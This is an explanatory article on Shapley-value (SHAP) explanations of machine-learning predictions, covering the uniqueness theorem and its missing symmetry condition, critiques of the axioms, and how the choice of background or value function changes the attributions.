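# Shapley-value explanations of machine-learning models: what is proved and how reliable they are in practice

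## How a Shapley value divides a prediction among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a positive or negative number. These numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output. SHAP calculates them using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced SHAP under that name in 2017 and proved that it is the only method of its type with three properties they considered desirable. Other researchers have since reported SHAP explanations that change from one run to the next, assign nonzero values to irrelevant inputs or can be manipulated. Whether these findings contradict the theorem depends on what it covers, which in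 turn depends on how the numbers are calculated.

### Predictions and attributions

A trained model is a function that software has fitted to past examples. Its inputs are called features, which for a lender's model might be an applicant's income, age and existing debts. Given one applicant's values, the model outputs a number, such as the probability of default, and this is its prediction. Anyone can see where the prediction of a small linear model came from, because each feature has a single coefficient, but nobody can see this in a model built from thousands of decision trees. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models are often the ones that even experts struggle to interpret, and that some users settle for a less accurate model because they can read it.

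An attribution is the number an explanation assigns to one feature as its share of one prediction. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Before considering any details about the passenger, the model gives a 32% chance of survival; with those details, it predicts 67%. The attributions account for the rise. Being female pushed the prediction up, travelling third class pulled it down, and being an adult pulled it down slightly.

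People want such breakdowns for practical reasons. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a 2016 paper on automated decisions, Datta, Sen and Zick consider someone turned down by a lender or insurer. An explanation might expose a wrong entry in that person's file, or show which factor would have to improve to reverse the decision. It might also help an oversight agency detect discrimination. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were thinking more of medicine, where practitioners were reluctant to use machine-learning models even when these outperformed the alternatives.

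Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". If either 1 is hidden, the other still makes the result 1, so by this test neither value matters, even though together they determine the result.

The problem also arises with real data. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then replaced features one at a time with random draws. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, replacing any one feature alone had no influence on the prediction. Measuring a feature's contribution therefore requires changing it together with others. There are many possible sets of other features to change, and game theory already had a rule for handling that choice.

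### Sharing out a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function, usually written v, that gives the worth of every coalition, or group the players could form. The empty coalition is worth zero. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in its worth when the player joins, which can vary greatly depending on who is already there.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines the value with a probability model. The players line up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player's value is their expected marginal contribution to the players ahead of them in the line.

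One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose one player has a left glove and two players have a right glove each. The three players can arrive in six different orders. The left-glove owner completes a pair in the four orders where someone else arrives first, so the value of that player is 4/6 of a dollar, or about 67 cents. Each right-glove owner completes a pair only by arriving second, right after the left-glove owner. This happens in one order out of six, so each gets about 17 cents. The three values add up to the dollar. The owner of the scarce glove gets most of the money, but the other two still get something, whereas Shapley notes that under a competitive price system the right gloves would sell for nothing because there are too many of them.

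The same average has a formula that runs over coalitions instead of orders. For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is a weight, and it looks more forbidding than it is. There are n! ways to order all the players. In how many of them do exactly the members of S come before i? The members of S can come in |S|! orders among themselves, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Multiply the two, divide by n!, and the result is the fraction of orders in which i joins precisely that coalition.

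Datta and colleagues give another interpretation of the weights. Each weight is the probability of drawing that coalition by choosing a size from 0 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then choosing uniformly among the coalitions of that size. With ten players, the empty coalition therefore has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four other players has a weight of 1/1,260. A player's contribution when it arrives first or last counts for far more than its contribution to any one coalition of intermediate size.

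### Fever and cough

To apply this to a model, let the features be the players and the prediction be the thing to divide. Lundberg and Lee use a tiny model that computes a sickness score from two symptoms. The score is 0 if a patient has neither fever nor cough, 5 if the patient has exactly one of them, and 2 if the patient has both. The task is to explain the score of a patient with both. Take "neither symptom" as the baseline and add the symptoms one at a time:

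| Order | Fever's contribution | Cough's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 |
| Average | (5 − 3)/2 = 1 | (5 − 3)/2 = 1 | 2 |

Each symptom gets an attribution of 1, and the two attributions sum to the score of 2. The even split is reasonable because the model treats the symptoms identically.

The attribution of 1 is harder to interpret, because neither symptom ever changes the score by 1. Each changes it by +5 or −3, depending on whether the other is already present. Although fever has a positive attribution, curing this patient's fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. A reader who assumes that removing an input with a positive attribution lowers the prediction would be wrong here, even though the calculation is correct. Datta and colleagues hope that one use of attributions will be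 advising people on how to reverse a decision, but such advice needs more than an attribution's sign.

### Turning a model into a game

The fever example is easy because "no fever" is a natural way for a feature to be absent. Most features have no natural absent value. A lender's model needs a number for income, and zero would mean that the applicant has no income, not that the income is unknown. So before using the Shapley formula, one must choose a value function, which defines the model's output when only a given coalition of features is present.

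One option is to retrain the model on each coalition of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this in earlier work but gave it up because the explanation requires the original training data and depends on the learning algorithm. Their 2010 method keeps a single trained model and averages its output over all possible values of the absent features, treating every value as equally likely.

That is enough to solve the "1 OR 1" puzzle. With both values hidden, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, and revealing the other afterwards adds nothing. Each value contributes 1/4 in one order and 0 in the other, so its attribution is the average, 1/8. The two attributions sum to 1/4, the difference between 3/4 and 1.

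Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as Shapley values in which a coalition's worth is the model's expected output given the values of the features in it. When no feature is present, this is the model's average output, which they call the base value.

In practice, the averages come from background data, such as the records of a hundred past applicants. The simplest method finds the output for the coalition "income only" by copying the new applicant's income into all hundred records, leaving the other values unchanged, and averaging the model's outputs. The average output on the original records is the base value. This method fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, so it can pair a very high income with the debts of someone who earns very little. The alternative is to draw only values that are likely given the present features, which is closer to the definition in the 2017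 paper but harder to compute. The two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction.

Even with the filling-in rule settled, the attributions depend on which rows are in the background data. Suppose the background data for the sickness score hold four patients: one with neither symptom, one with fever only, one with cough only and one with both. The base value is now their average score, (0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3, instead of 0. With fever known and cough unknown, the expected score is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. Fever contributes 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 if it comes first and 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 if it comes second, which averages to −0.5. Cough also gets −0.5, and 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Both attributions have changed sign, although the model and the patient are the same. The old and new attributions are both correct, but they compare the patient's score of 2 with different base values, first the 0 of a healthy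 person and then the background average of 3. Readers need the base value to know which comparison an attribution explains.

In both versions, the contributions sum to the prediction minus the base value, as they always do. Within any one order, each feature's contribution starts where the previous one ended, so the total is the full difference between the base value and the prediction. Averaging over orders preserves this total. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it is one of the three properties in their theorem.

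For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, all this averaging collapses into something much simpler: the attribution is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If a credit score rises by 2 points per $1,000 of income and an applicant earns $10,000 less than the average, income gets −20. (The 2017 paper gives the base value for this case as the model's intercept. For the sum to work it has to be the average prediction, and the two coincide only when the averages of the features, multiplied by their coefficients, cancel out.)

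For other models, each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions to evaluate. Thirty features give more than a billion, so software usually has to estimate SHAP values or use the structure of a particular type of model.

### From Shapley's paper to SHAP

All of the ingredients existed before 2017. Shapley's 1953 paper proposed putting a number on the "value" of playing a game, and *Introduction to the Shapley value* (2009) describes game theorists' sustained interest in the idea since then. It has long been used to measure voters' power. Datta and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, where swing states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to have more power over the result than California or Texas, even though those two states have more electors.

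When the predictors in a regression are strongly correlated, the coefficients become unreliable guides to which predictor matters, and a plainly useful predictor can appear to contribute a negative amount. To get around this, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value to divide the explanatory power of a whole regression among its predictors. Their results therefore describe a model in general, not its output for one person.

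The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing the use of Shapley values to explain individual predictions. They also showed that sampling random orders of the inputs makes the calculation feasible, and tried the method on a model that predicts whether breast cancer will recur. For one patient, the explanation attributed a favourable prediction mostly to a low number of positive lymph nodes. They report that oncologists found this type of explanation very useful, but give no measurements to support this.

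Datta and colleagues arrived at much the same calculation out of concern about discrimination. They imagine a removal firm whose hiring model uses both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The model approves 20% of women. Replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random one leaves that rate unchanged, but replacing her lifting ability with a random value raises it. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, even though its decisions correlate with gender. This test works only because the random replacement ignores the correlation between the two features. Datta and colleagues compute their Shapley values by starting from the complete input and randomising features away, whereas SHAP starts with no features and adds them. Averaged over all orders, both methods give the same shares if they use the same rule to fill in missing features.

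By then there were rival methods that did not use game theory. The best known was LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one input. In November 2016, Lundberg and Lee argued in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that LIME and several techniques for neural networks were all approximating the same quantity, which they called "expectation Shapley" values. The paper also introduced a chart that starts at the base value and reaches the prediction through red segments that push it up and blue segments that push it down. They tried it on a model of 2,000 decision trees that predicts income from census data. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, and they suggested this was because many people had reported a joint income. The chart supports the finding about marital status, but the explanation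 is a guess about the data that no attribution could confirm.

In the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee replaced the name with SHAP and made the argument general. Six existing methods, including LIME and the earlier Shapley-based ones, explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. Among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values satisfy the theorem's conditions. The code released with the paper grew into the SHAP software, an open-source Python library that computes or estimates SHAP values for many types of model.

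People now use the library on more than tabular data, including on multimodal models, which take in images or video together with text. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) applied it to six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The players were every video frame and every word, and the payout was the model's raw score for an answer. Individual frames consistently counted for less than individual words. For FrozenBiLM, one of the older models, the whole video received 9% of the total attribution on a set of questions designed to be unanswerable without watching all of it, while the text of the answer options received 58%. Absent frames were replaced with black images and absent words with blank spaces, rather than with values from background rows.

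## The proof that SHAP is the only method with its three properties

Many ways of dividing a prediction among features are locally accurate. For example, a rule could assign the entire difference between the prediction and the base value to the alphabetically first feature, and the sum would still be right. Lundberg and Lee claimed in 2017 that the Shapley value is the only locally accurate method that also satisfies missingness and consistency. Their theorem is false as published because it also needs symmetry, which they left out as redundant. With symmetry added, the Shapley value is the only method that has all four properties.

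### The three properties

The theorem is about additive explanations, which have the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the base value and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Let v(S) be the model's output, under the chosen value function, when only the features in coalition S are present, so that v(∅) is the base value. The properties for a prediction f(x) are then:

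- Local accuracy: f(x) equals φ₀ plus the sum of φᵢ over the features present in x.
- Missingness: if x lacks feature i, then φᵢ = 0.
- Consistency: take two models with value functions v and v′. If v′(S) − v′(S∖{i}) ≥ v(S) − v(S∖{i}) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v′) ≥ φᵢ(v). Here S∖{i} means S without feature i.

Consistency compares two models on the same input. If a developer changes a model so that feature i adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution must not fall. The property does not limit how much an explanation can change when the input changes or when someone computes it again.

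Missingness barely restricts the attributions, because it applies only to features that the explained input lacks, such as a failed measurement. A table with a value in every cell has no such features. Missingness is easy to confuse with a separate axiom, which requires that a feature the model never uses get zero.

### Shapley's axioms and Young's

Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, which authors now usually count as four. Under efficiency, the players' shares add up to the worth of the full coalition. Under symmetry, two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity concerns two games with the same players: if v + w is the game in which each coalition earns its worth in v plus its worth in w, a player's share of v + w is the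 sum of the player's shares of v and w. (Shapley's own list had three items, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records, because he folded efficiency and the null player into one.)

In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young derived the same value from three axioms. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, so is the player's share. Lundberg and Lee's theorem restates Young's in terms of models.

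| Shapley, 1953 | Young, 1985 | Lundberg and Lee, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Efficiency | Local accuracy |
| Symmetry | Symmetry | Left out as redundant |
| Null player and additivity | Strong monotonicity | Consistency |
| No counterpart | No counterpart | Missingness |

A game must give the empty coalition a worth of zero, but a model's base value is usually not zero. Subtracting the base value from every v(S) meets this requirement and leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

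### Why the Shapley value qualifies

The weights in the Shapley formula are all positive and add up to 1, so a feature's attribution is a weighted average of its marginal contributions. If none of those contributions falls when the model changes, their average cannot fall either, which proves consistency. The proof requires only that no weight is negative, so many other weighted averages are also consistent.

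### Why no other rule does

Uniqueness is harder to prove. Shapley's and Young's proofs both use the fact that any game is a sum of simple games, where each simple game pays a fixed amount if all the members of a particular team are present and nothing otherwise. The sickness score, which is 5 for fever or cough alone and 2 for both, is the sum of three simple games: 5 for fever, 5 for cough and −8 for the pair.

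Shapley's axioms determine how each piece is divided. A player outside the team is a null player and gets nothing, while the team's members are interchangeable and so split the amount equally. Additivity means that each player's total is the sum of its shares. Fever gets 5 from its own piece and −4 from the pair's, for a total of 1, which matches the average over the two orders.

Young's argument has to manage without additivity. It uses a consequence of monotonicity: if a feature's marginal contributions are identical in two games, its share must be identical too, because neither share can be lower than the other. The pieces can then go back in one at a time:

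1. Start with only the −8 for the pair. Fever and cough are interchangeable, so each gets −4.
2. Add the 5 for fever. Cough's marginal contributions have not changed, so it keeps its −4. The two symptoms together are now worth −3, which leaves 1 for fever.
3. Add the 5 for cough. This time fever's marginal contributions have not changed, so it keeps its 1. The total is now 2, which leaves 1 for cough.

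Each step had only one possible result. In larger games, several features may belong to every piece, but these features are interchangeable, so they split equally what remains of the total after the other features receive their shares.

Without symmetry, the first step doesn't determine how to split the −8 between fever and cough. Suppose a rule assigns all of it to cough. In the second step, cough keeps −8 and fever gets 5, and in the third step cough ends up with −3. These are the contributions in the order "fever, then cough". They add up to 2, and a rule that always used this order would be consistent.

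### The missing condition

Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), shows that consistency does not imply symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee argued in their supplementary material that it does. The thesis defines a rule that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with how much the output drops when it is removed. It proves that this rule has all three of the 2017 properties, then applies it to a model that outputs 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features and 3 with both. The two features are interchangeable, but the rule gives one of them 2 and the other 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

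Adding symmetry creates a new problem if it also applies to features that the input lacks. Suppose one of two interchangeable features is absent. Missingness requires its attribution to be zero, and symmetry then requires the same for the other feature, so nothing is left to account for the prediction. Van Batenburg therefore restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present. The weights in the published formula need the same correction because they also count absent features. In one of the thesis's examples, one of three features is absent, and the published formula gives attributions that sum to 1 when the prediction is 2.

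The repaired theorem requires local accuracy, missingness, and the restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. The thesis proves in full that the Shapley value meets these conditions and that explanations meeting them correspond to Young's solutions for games. It relies on Young's paper for the last step, which is that the solution for games is unique. The thesis also fully proves Lundberg and Lee's second theorem, which recasts the calculation as a weighted regression.

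An undated comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, finds the same error. Its author, who had discussed the matter with the SHAP paper's authors, also shows that any weighting of the orders has the 2017 properties if the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The original proof assumes at one line that the features' names cannot affect the explanation, which is a stronger assumption than symmetry.

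The comment's example is a hypothetical health worker with a fever, no cough and a positive swab for COVID-19. An analyst puts the chance of infection at 10% before learning these facts and at 98% afterwards. Averaging over all six orders of learning them gives the swab about 84 percentage points, the fever 7 and the lack of a cough −3. But clinics rarely take a swab before asking about symptoms. Averaging over only the two orders that put the swab last gives it 83 points, the fever 10 and the lack of a cough −5. Both rules are consistent and produce scores that add up to the 88-point rise.

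Symmetry is therefore a substantive choice, which suits someone who has no reason to put one feature before another but may not suit someone who knows which features cause which others. Frye, Feige and Rowat give it up for this reason in their proposal for "asymmetric Shapley values", which can, for instance, use only orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss the proposal in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

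### Two trees

Widely used measures of feature importance lacked consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) demonstrates this with two decision trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. A decision tree is a series of questions, here one about each symptom, with a score at the end of each branch. In Model A, the score is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same, except that it adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B.

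Because cough matters more in Model B, that tree splits on cough first, while Model A splits on fever first. This reordering distorts the credit assigned by the Saabas method, which was then the only tree-specific method Lundberg and colleagues knew of for explaining individual predictions. The method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average score to the feature used at that split. For a patient with both symptoms, Model A's average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split. Model B's average rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and from 50 to 90 at the fever split, so cough's credit drops from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B.

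Each feature's SHAP value is the average of what it adds across the two possible orders. In Model A, cough adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes after fever, so its SHAP value is 30. In Model B, it adds 25 or 45, so its SHAP value is 35. Fever adds 20 or 40 in both models, so its SHAP value stays at 30.

| Measure | Cough, A | Cough, B | Fever, A | Fever, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
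| Saabas | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Gain and split count describe a whole model, not one prediction. Gain is how much a feature's questions reduce squared error, and split count is how many questions use the feature. Both give cough a lower score in the model that relies on it more. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much the error grows, correctly ranks cough above fever in Model B. SHAP is therefore not the only consistent method, but permutation importance does not divide a prediction among the features.

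The Saabas method fails because it takes its order of features from the tree, and that order changes when the model does. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the use of a single order, but that cannot be quite right. A rule that always put fever first would also use a single order, and it would give cough 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B.

In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, an earlier version of the work, Lundberg and Lee (2017) compared SHAP and Saabas values on a model of 300 trees trained to predict a cognitive score for 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. They grouped the participants by each type of attribution, and the groups based on SHAP values accounted for more of the variation in the score. This suggests that SHAP values were more useful for grouping the participants, though the experiment could not show whether consistency was the reason.

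### Models with several outputs

The theorem concerns a model that outputs one number. Many models output several, and software normally explains each output separately. A rule could instead explain them jointly, for example by letting a feature's credit for one output affect its credit for another. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule satisfying Shapley's four axioms must explain each output separately.

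The reason is that the argument about teams still holds when each team earns a list of numbers, one for each output, instead of a single number. Outsiders still get nothing and members still split the list equally, so credit for one output never depends on the others, and additivity extends this to every game. The paper's example is a neural network that predicts age, a metabolic risk score and sex from 75 blood and clinical measurements. A joint explanation of these three outputs would have to break an axiom. Biccari and colleagues present the result as conditional on the axioms and accept that someone might reasonably relax one to get a joint explanation.

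If two models' predictions never differ by more than 1 point on the data, their exact conditional SHAP values for the same input provably never differ by more than 2 points. Conditional SHAP fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. Other ways of filling them in can produce unrealistic inputs, on which models that agree on the data may disagree widely.

### What the theorem takes as given

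Lundberg and Lee state their result "for a given simplified input mapping", which means for a value function that somebody has already chosen. The theorem shows that there is only one way to divide credit among the features under that value function, but not which value function to choose. Conditional SHAP and marginal SHAP, which ignores the present features when it fills in the absent ones, each give the unique answer for their own value function.

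The proof also takes the list of features as given. Kumar and colleagues show that including the same information twice can change the attributions. Suppose the records for Model A from the trees contain two identical columns for cough. Under conditional SHAP, knowing either column is as good as knowing both. Fever now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders, down from half, and its attribution rises from 30 to 33.3. The cough columns get 13.3 each, or 26.7 together, where a single column had 30, although the model's predictions are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason if only one of them included a stand-in for a sensitive feature.

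The theorem covers only additive explanations. A list of the smallest changes that would reverse a decision is not an additive explanation, so the theorem doesn't show whether it is better or worse than SHAP.

### "Consistent" and "accurate"

Some of the dispute over SHAP comes from two words that have a narrow meaning in the theorem and broader ones elsewhere.

| Sense of the word | What to compare | Does the theorem guarantee it? |
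|---|---|---|
| Consistent: monotone across models | Attributions from two models for the same input | Yes, for exact values |
| Consistent: repeatable | Two runs on the same model and input | No |
| Consistent: in agreement | SHAP and another method, or a person's judgement | No |
| Accurate: adds up | The sum of the attributions and the prediction | Yes |
| Accurate: well estimated | The computed value and the exact Shapley value | No |
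| Accurate: true of the model | The attribution and the model's actual behaviour | No |

The SHAP paper uses "consistency" and "accuracy" in both technical and everyday senses. Lundberg and Lee define consistency as a property of pairs of models, but they also use the heading "Consistency with Human Intuition" for a survey of how people divide credit. They define local accuracy in terms of sums, but they also call one sampling method more accurate than another because it gets closer to the exact values.

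Exact SHAP values computed with fixed background data are the same every time. Software that estimates them by sampling random orders or coalitions gives slightly different values on each run, and *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) is about reducing that variation. The variation does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to exact values.

Checking the sum will not reveal a bad estimate either. For the sickness score, an estimate from the single order "fever, then cough" gives 5 and −3, which add up to 2, as the correct values of 1 and 1 do. The Saabas values for both trees also add up to the correct total.

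The last sense in the table causes the most serious disagreement. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which a feature's exact Shapley value is nonzero even though the feature is irrelevant to the prediction under a logical definition of relevance. An attribution can therefore be locally accurate and free of estimation error but mislead a reader who takes it to identify the features that determine the prediction.

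### Objections to the axioms

A critic can accept the proof but reject its assumptions. Kumar and colleagues focus on additivity. They note that uniqueness depends on having all three of symmetry, null player and additivity, because for any two of them, some other way of dividing the total satisfies those two and breaks the third. Adding two games has no obvious meaning when the games are explanations of predictions. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook by the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, which calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

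To show how much additivity contributes, Kumar and colleagues drop it and construct another rule that gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among the other players. In a linear model where income contributes 10 points and age contributes 2, this rule assigns 6 to each, which is useless as an explanation. The critics agree that additivity is needed to get sensible numbers for linear models, but they object that it does not produce them for other models.

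Young's theorem answers part of this, because it does not assume additivity. It shows that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and consistency. The equal-split rule fails consistency. In the same example, if income's contribution rises from 10 to 20, both features get 11. Returning income's contribution to 10 cuts age's share from 11 to 6, although age's marginal contributions are the same in both models. A defender of SHAP can thus drop additivity as an assumption, but then has to defend consistency, which is at least a statement about models that a user can understand.

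Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, replies differently, by showing that the axioms need not apply to all games at once. They determine the Shapley value of a game even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, in which only some of the players take part. For a model, this removes any need to combine explanations of unrelated predictions. Additivity is also useful in practice. Many models are sums of hundreds of trees, and Lundberg and colleagues rely on additivity to get the SHAP values of such a model by summing those of its trees.

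Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its features together. Suppose there are three independent features, each with an average of zero, and the input is 10, 0.1 and 2. The prediction is 2. The expected output is zero until all three features are included, so the last one added gets all the credit. Averaged over all orderings, each feature gets 2/3, regardless of its size. But the same change to each feature has very different effects. Adding 1 to the first raises the prediction to 2.2, adding 1 to the third raises it to 3, and adding 1 to the second raises it to 22.

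Efficiency and symmetry alone force the equal split, because the game has a single team that contains every feature. Additivity plays no part, although Kumar and colleagues present the result as a problem with additivity. Avoiding the equal split requires changing efficiency, symmetry or the value function. The alternative is to accept that the attributions serve a different purpose, which is to divide up the gap between the prediction and the average. All three features are equally necessary for that gap.

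*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* argues that symmetry makes more sense for teams of people than for features. If some team members cost more to recruit than others, the cost can be subtracted from the team's earnings, and then the order of recruitment hardly matters. But the price of an X-ray can't be subtracted from a probability of fracture, so the order still matters. Doctors examine an arm before they X-ray it partly because an examination is cheap, and averaging over both orders can understate what the examination usually tells them.

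Kumar and colleagues also criticize the averaging itself. They cite research finding that people explain events by picking out a few relevant contrasts rather than blending all possible ones. They give the example of a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to name the temperature as the explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, the same shares as in Shapley's market with one left glove and two right gloves. The ranking matches what people say, but the critics object to the division into shares because it does not match how people explain the event.

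Their simplest example is a model with one feature, x, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's output is 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, while the average score is 0. Because there is only one feature, local accuracy alone determines its attribution, +2. As with the fever, the positive sign is not a guide to action, because raising x any further would lower the score.

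## Proofs that the explanation depends on what a missing feature means

The uniqueness theorem holds for any value function, so it doesn't determine how to fill in absent features. Lundberg and Lee defined their explanations with one value function and calculated them with two others. These three functions can give very different explanations of the same prediction.

### From a conditional expectation to an average row

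Computing the expected output in the 2017 definition requires knowing how the absent features vary among cases that share the present values, which is hard to estimate for more than a few features. Lundberg and Lee therefore simplify the expectation. They first assume that the features are independent, so values for the absent features can be drawn from anywhere in the data, whatever the present values are. They then assume that the model is linear, so running it once with the absent features set to their averages gives the same result as averaging many outputs.

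Each stage of this derivation is a value function in its own right. For an input x and a coalition S:

- Conditional SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over cases that match x on the features in S.
- Marginal SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the average output when the absent features take their values from background rows, whatever the present values are.
- Baseline SHAP uses v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), the output when the absent features take their values from a single reference input b.

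The last step of the derivation is baseline SHAP with b set to the average of every feature. The fever and cough calculation that started from a patient with neither symptom also used baseline SHAP. Marginal SHAP is the average of baseline SHAP over the background data, using each row in turn as b.

If the features are independent, conditional and marginal SHAP are the same. Otherwise, they are generally based on different games and give different Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator in the 2017 paper, assumes the features are independent, so people who run it get marginal SHAP even if they cite the definition of conditional SHAP.

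Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold" SHAP, and conditional SHAP is also called "observational" or "on-manifold" SHAP. The manifold is the set of inputs that can realistically occur.

### Credit for a copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2.

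| | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Worth with no features | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worth with x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| Worth with x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Worth with both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 1/4 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the worth they assign to x₂ alone. Under conditional SHAP, knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output is 1. Marginal SHAP draws x₁ from the data regardless of x₂, so the expected output is 1/2. In the conditional game, whichever feature is added first therefore raises the expected output by 1/2, and the other adds nothing.

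Janzing and colleagues explain that giving 1/4 to x₂, which the model does not use, does not violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game and not the model. In the conditional game, x₂ adds 1/2 when it comes first, so it is not a null player.

Marginal SHAP avoids this problem by running the model on inputs that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. That does no harm here, but it can mislead when the model computes 101x₁ − 100x₂ instead. This model's output is the same as before on every row that can occur, and conditional SHAP still gives each feature 1/4. Marginal SHAP gives +50.5 to x₁ and −50 to x₂. These values add up to 1/2 and describe the formula correctly, but they suggest two large opposing influences in a model whose output on real data is always 0 or 1.

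### A change of background

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the background mean, even if the features are correlated. Suppose a lender's linear model adds 2 points for each year in the current job, and an applicant has been in theirs for 5 years. The attribution is 2 × (5 − 3) = +4 against a background of recent applicants with a mean of 3 years, but 2 × (5 − 6) = −2 against a background of established customers with a mean of 6.

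The base value makes up the difference, as it did for the sickness score. If the background is a random sample, its mean also shifts slightly with each new draw.

Baseline SHAP depends on the reference input in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates this with a model that multiplies two features, explained at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature already has its input value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1.

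This dependence can be useful. An explanation for a rejected loan applicant might use a reference person of the same age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) propose this idea in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, but they concede that there is sometimes no obvious reference.

### Properties of the game and properties of the model

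Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. The axioms constrain the game v, but people read them as guarantees about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restated several properties in terms of the model and looked for versions of SHAP that violate them.

| Property of the model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
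| A feature that the model never uses gets zero | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| If the output never falls as a feature rises, neither does the feature's attribution | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Features that the model treats alike get equal attributions when their values are equal | Holds if their reference values are equal | Can fail if their distributions differ | Can fail |

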